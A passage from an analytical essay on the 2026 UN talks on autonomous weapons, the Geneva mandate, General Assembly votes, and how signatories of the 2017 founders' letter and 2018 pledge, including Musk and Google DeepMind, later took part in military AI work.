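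Russia still objected, reportedly to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The conference ended shortly before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

Independent reports support much of this. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Russia repeatedly taking the floor on Friday with objections and small amendments. The final document that UNODA published as adopted also matches the outcome Løvold describes. In it, states ask the GGE to produce an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature, and the word "negotiate" does not appear. The document does not name the states that objected,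 and Løvold is the only source for the order of the night's concessions.

The evidence against the two powers in Løvold's title is also uneven. Several accounts of the last day describe Russia's objections. The United States had argued openly against binding rules, and Reuters saw its delegates conferring with the Russians around the Swiss chair, but none of these reports identifies a phrase that the United States removed that night.

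The majority could have refused the final wording, but then the GGE would have had no new mandate. Brazil was one of the seven states that wanted a protocol within a year, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters on the last day, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." Russia had less to lose if the talks failed, because it saw no need for new rules.

### What the parties decided

The mandate gives the instrument more content than Løvold's phrase "with no clear content" suggests. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The GGE must consider whether that law needs codifying and developing. It must also recommend in its report a legal nature and form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

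The verb "elaborate" can refer to drafting a binding treaty, as it did in 2019 when the General Assembly set up the committee that drafted the UN convention on cybercrime. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the GGE has to write a text before its members agree on its legal force. A delegation that expects a treaty will want precise duties, and one that expects a political declaration may accept those duties because they will not bind it.

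The group will meet in Geneva from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The chair will brief the annual meeting of the parties that November, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting. The group must adopt its report by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a recommendation for a protocol. Even if the group recommended one, the parties would still have to adopt it.

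Campaigners called the outcome a failure. Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, criticised a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people could view it either positively or negatively. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

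Nakamitsu's view has some support in the text. The 2023 mandate was only for elements of an instrument, whereas the new one is for the instrument itself and allows two years instead of three. The treaty's supporters also got the 2028 date, and the United States did not get the longer timetable or the explicitly non-binding text it wanted. But the campaigners are right about the main question. The states that refused to negotiate in November 2026 can refuse to recommend a protocol in 2028, and the new mandate adds no consequences for refusing.

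### What the majorities support

The number of states in favour depends on the question:

- **Starting negotiations on the basis of the GGE's text.** Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 supporters by August 2026, and Human Rights Watch gave 76 after the September session. Seventy of these were High Contracting Parties, a majority of the 128.
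- **A legally binding instrument.** The campaign counted 98 states halfway through the Review Conference, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.
- **A complete ban.** Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states in 2020. That figure is old, and the proposals of 2026 mostly followed the two-tier approach, so neither of the larger counts measures support for a ban.

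The largest majorities have come from the General Assembly. Its First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament, approved resolutions on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. On 29 October 2026 it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Almost as many countries voted in favour in 2026 as in 2023, but the resolutions have become more demanding, and the United States has switched from voting in favour to voting against.

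These votes cannot alter a CCW decision, because the CCW is a separate treaty with its own members and procedures. The Assembly can only make recommendations to those members, but it can convene its own negotiations by majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the text by vote within a week. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, though no nuclear-armed state took part. A group of governments could also negotiate without the UN, as Canada and its partners did on landmines.

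Some campaigners in Geneva called for negotiations outside the CCW. The 163 votes for the resolution do not show that enough governments would follow them, because it asked for negotiations inside the CCW. Japan has long argued for staying in the CCW. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it said that rules would be effective only if all the states concerned took part, including those with advanced technology. A treaty without China, Russia and the United States would not cover the largest arsenals.

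A protocol adopted by consensus would not necessarily bind Russia or the United States either. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and by May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the one on blinding lasers. Either country could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then never ratify it.

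## What the letter changed, and what its signatories did next

The founders had no vote in Geneva, so their letter could affect the talks only if their standing in the industry drew enough attention to persuade governments to change what the GGE was doing. The letter did draw attention, but there is little sign that it did more. There is better evidence about the signatories themselves, some of whom now run companies that supply AI to the American military.

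### Attention without a new mandate

When news broke in February 2026 that Musk's companies had entered a Pentagon drone contest, Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* opened with Musk's signing of the 2017 letter. Like the press release, the article described the letter as a call for a ban.

An open letter can also get its organisers a hearing. In an interview from about 2017, *Australia's Leading AI Expert Is Worried the Army Is Creating a Terminator*, VICE asked Walsh what had come of the researchers' 2015 letter. He mentioned three invitations to speak at the United Nations, but no government that had changed its mind. He said China had at first been the main obstacle and Russia was now much of the problem. The founders were supposed to add industry's backing to the researchers' effort.

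The letter had no obvious effect on the talks. The GGE met in November 2017, as the founders had asked, but Rowland had already intended to hold that session. A year after the letter, the group still rejected a mandate to negotiate.

More states did call for a ban. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted 26 that had announced support for "some type of ban" by April 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) lists 30, the same number that Rosert and Sauer counted in 2020. But campaigners were lobbying governments throughout this period, and each GGE session gave delegations another chance to take a position. The list also does not give the states' reasons.

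If anything, the list of 30 states is evidence against the founders' influence. Founders would probably have the most influence with their own governments, but the list does not include the United States, Britain, Canada or Denmark, the home countries of Musk, Suleyman, Gariepy's firm and Østergaard's firm, respectively. Nor does it include India, where a sizeable group of signatories came from. Half of the 30 states are in Latin America. China is the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list, though founders from all five had signed the letter. China abstained when the General Assembly called for negotiations in October 2026.

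A diplomat quoting the founders in Geneva would not settle the question either, since governments often quote experts who already agree with them. A government that reversed its position after August 2017 and cited the founders' warning as its reason would be better evidence.

### Belfield's study of AI activism

The idea that AI experts influenced the talks has some scholarly support. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 by researchers, technology workers and people who study or campaign on AI. Belfield, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, drew on published accounts and anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats. He applied two theories to these campaigns, one about how networks of experts come to influence policy and the other about when workers can win concessions from their employers.

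Belfield concluded that the community had put autonomous weapons "firmly on the international agenda", but had not been able to secure a ban or stop military research. Belfield based this conclusion on selected cases and did not try to estimate what governments would have done without the activism. The conclusion also has very little to do with the founders. CCW members agreed to take up the subject in late 2013, almost four years before the founders wrote their letter. Belfield gives that letter a single sentence, placing it after the researchers' letter, when the GGE replaced the informal meetings, and does not credit it with any result.

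The successes in the study came from people who could withhold their work or cooperation. In April 2018, 50 researchers vowed to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed it was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. That same month, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Skilled AI workers were scarce, so Google had reason to worry about losing them. The founders had no similar leverage over the CCW's members, and offered them free technical advice.

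The founders may also have written too late. Belfield cites research suggesting that experts have the most influence while an issue is new and officials still treat it as technical. By August 2017, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons informally for three years, and some had firm positions.

*The Machines Aren't Waiting*, published in late 2025 by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian member of the campaign for a ban, similarly argues that governments in the years that followed understood the problem but lacked the political will to act. It mentions warnings from Russell, Bengio and "even Elon Musk". If the paper is right, more warnings from experts would have made little difference.

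### From a request to a promise

The founders' letter asked governments to act but did not bind any company. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute announced a pledge whose signatories agreed that no one should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. They also promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support others who did. *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), published by DSIAC, a Pentagon information service, noted that the signatories had never before made such a promise individually.

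More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals supported the pledge when it was announced. Musk and Hassabis signed it, and so did Google DeepMind as an organisation. The pledge has no end date and no procedure for checking whether anyone keeps it.

The pledge is narrower than the headlines suggested. It applies when "no person makes the final decision to authorize lethal force". As Conn explained at the time, it leaves out drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory can therefore sell a great deal to armed forces without breaking it.

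Several people behind the founders' letter kept campaigning. Walsh helped organise the pledge, and Gariepy's company signed it. Gariepy called the spread of these weapons "a clear and present danger" to people in every country. Russell also signed the pledge, and in 2018 he and three co-authors published an article defending *Slaughterbots*, a campaign film about small killer drones.

### Musk and the drone contest

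In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest for software that would turn a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a mixed fleet of drones and other unmanned vehicles. The contest offered up to $100 million in total, probably for several winners, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Companies had to complete each round to reach the next, and successful ones could go straight to further contracts.

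SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, Musk's AI company, were among the entrants in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone technology, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). SpaceX was already a defence contractor, but for rockets and satellites. Bloomberg contrasted the entry with Musk's earlier support for the argument against "new tools for killing people", a phrase from the researchers' letter.

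The contest has no public result yet. It was supposed to last six months, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. But on 19 November the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, said only that it would publish the results when the contest was complete. Its announcement, in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), named no contestants, so it is unclear whether Musk's companies were still competing.

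Entering the contest could not breach the founders' letter, but whether it breached the pledge is less clear. Musk signed the pledge as an individual, so one could argue that it does not bind SpaceX. That argument is weak because he runs the company, especially as the pledge covers both participating in and supporting the development of these weapons.

Whether the drones would choose their own targets depends largely on the orders they receive. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon group behind the contest, wants commanders to describe in plain language the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities. A commander who orders an attack on one particular ship has chosen the target. But if the order is to destroy any enemy vessel in a strait and the drones pick the vessels, the system is the kind of weapon the signatories promised not to help build.

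Donovan also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. This is a real requirement, but an operator can understand an attack without having approved its targets. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon says the later rounds include finding targets and eventually attacking them. Several defence officials wanted generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to translate commands but not control the drones. If the Pentagon adopted that limit, it would help Musk's case, though other software in the system could still choose the targets.

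A company could take a smaller role in the contest, as OpenAI did. It entered through a partner, Applied Intuition, and limited its contribution to functions such as voice control. Its technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or select targets. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the whole project.

Entering the contest did not clearly break the pledge, because nobody outside the programme knows whether a person or a machine would choose the targets. Completing the later rounds probably would break it, unless a person had to approve each target or precisely defined group of targets.

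On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, appointed Musk to lead Project Meridian, a study of the technology that American forces will need in future wars. The other two directors are Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the arms company Anduril, and the politician Newt Gingrich. According to *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026), the directors must report by 28 January 2027 on which weapons to pursue and how to start developing them, in fields that include AI, autonomy and robotics. If they recommend weapons that choose their own targets, it will be hard to deny that Musk has supported the development of such weapons.

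Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, also objects that such a study lets defence contractors plan purchases they may profit from. Musk's own reasons are harder to find. Tangermann attributed the change to lucrative government contracts, and noted that Musk had not mentioned the drone work when describing SpaceX's merger with xAI that February.

### Hassabis and Google's principles

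Google has explained itself more fully. After the protests over Project Maven, it published AI principles in 2018 that ruled out using the technology for weapons or surveillance. It removed those promises in February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, co-wrote *Responsible AI*, the Google blog post that presented the new version. They did not disclose in the post who made the decision.

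Hassabis and Manyika wrote that AI had changed rapidly since 2018 and become a general-purpose technology, and that governments and international bodies had published standards that companies could rely on. They also argued that democracies should lead in AI as countries competed for leadership, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". Google replaced its old promises with a commitment to follow international law, respect human rights, and weigh the benefits and risks of each project.

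The post does not mention weapons, so it never explains why these reasons required Google to drop that particular promise. The argument from competition also fits poorly with the letters Hassabis had signed earlier. The researchers' letter of 2015 described competition between major powers as the danger, and ten years later Hassabis gave it as a reason for working more closely with governments.

Still, dropping the principles did not in itself break the 2018 pledge. The pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons, while Google's promise had covered weapons in general, and the post does not withdraw DeepMind's or Hassabis's signature.

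Google entered the same drone contest as SpaceX and got through the selection, then withdrew on 11 February 2026. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), but the review may not have been the reason. On 1 May, however, the Department of War named Google among eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for classified military networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported.

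Such an agreement makes the pledge hard to keep or even to check. A general-purpose model on a classified network might summarise documents or help select targets, and its maker may never find out which. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had insisted that it could use commercial AI for anything American law allows, whatever the maker's rules. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon refused to guarantee Anthropic, another AI company, that it would not use Anthropic's models to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. Google says it oversees its public-sector work, but if it accepted the Pentagon's terms, DeepMind cannot be sure that its models will stay out of the weapons it promised not to support.

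Some of its staff thought the company had given in. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, describes a failed campaign inside the company against the Pentagon deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that Hassabis insisted Google's principles "haven't changed". The published wording had clearly changed, so perhaps Hassabis meant the values behind it. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts.

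These protests achieved less than those of 2018, and Google signed the agreement despite opposition from some of its own researchers. Belfield had described AI employees as able to block military work that both managers and the government wanted, but had warned that their power might decline as more people trained in the field. This may or may not explain the difference. Suleyman had no part in Google's decisions, having left the company in 2022 and joined Microsoft in 2024.

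### "We do not have long to act"

The founders did not say when the dangers they warned of would arrive, so their warning is hard to test. By 2025, weapons with some of the abilities they feared were in use. On 1 June that year, Ukraine sent 117 drones against long-range bomber bases deep inside Russia. People chose the targets, according to Project Ploughshares, but a drone that had locked on could follow and strike its target even if jamming cut it off from its operator.

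The attack falls short of what the founders warned about, because the machines finished attacks that people had started. It would probably fall under the GGE's exception for attacks whose target and timing people have fixed. Project Ploughshares also writes that loitering munitions, which circle an area before they attack, have appeared in battle with the ability to identify and strike targets by themselves. That is closer to the letter's warning, although an operator may still approve each strike.

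Governments were openly working towards more autonomy. "We strive for full autonomy," Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, told *The Guardian*. The United States started its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of unmanned systems, though by August 2025 it had reportedly received only hundreds. China has worked on a large aircraft that could carry 100 autonomous drones. Hegseth plans to open an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to Turse, he suggested that the military would test its weapons on battlefields whenever it could.

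The arms race that the founders wanted governments to prevent was therefore under way before the CCW had agreed on any binding rule. There is less evidence so far to support their fear of terrorists with autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares reports that armed groups have used drones in at least nine African countries. However, a group can fly a cheap drone by remote control, without any autonomy.
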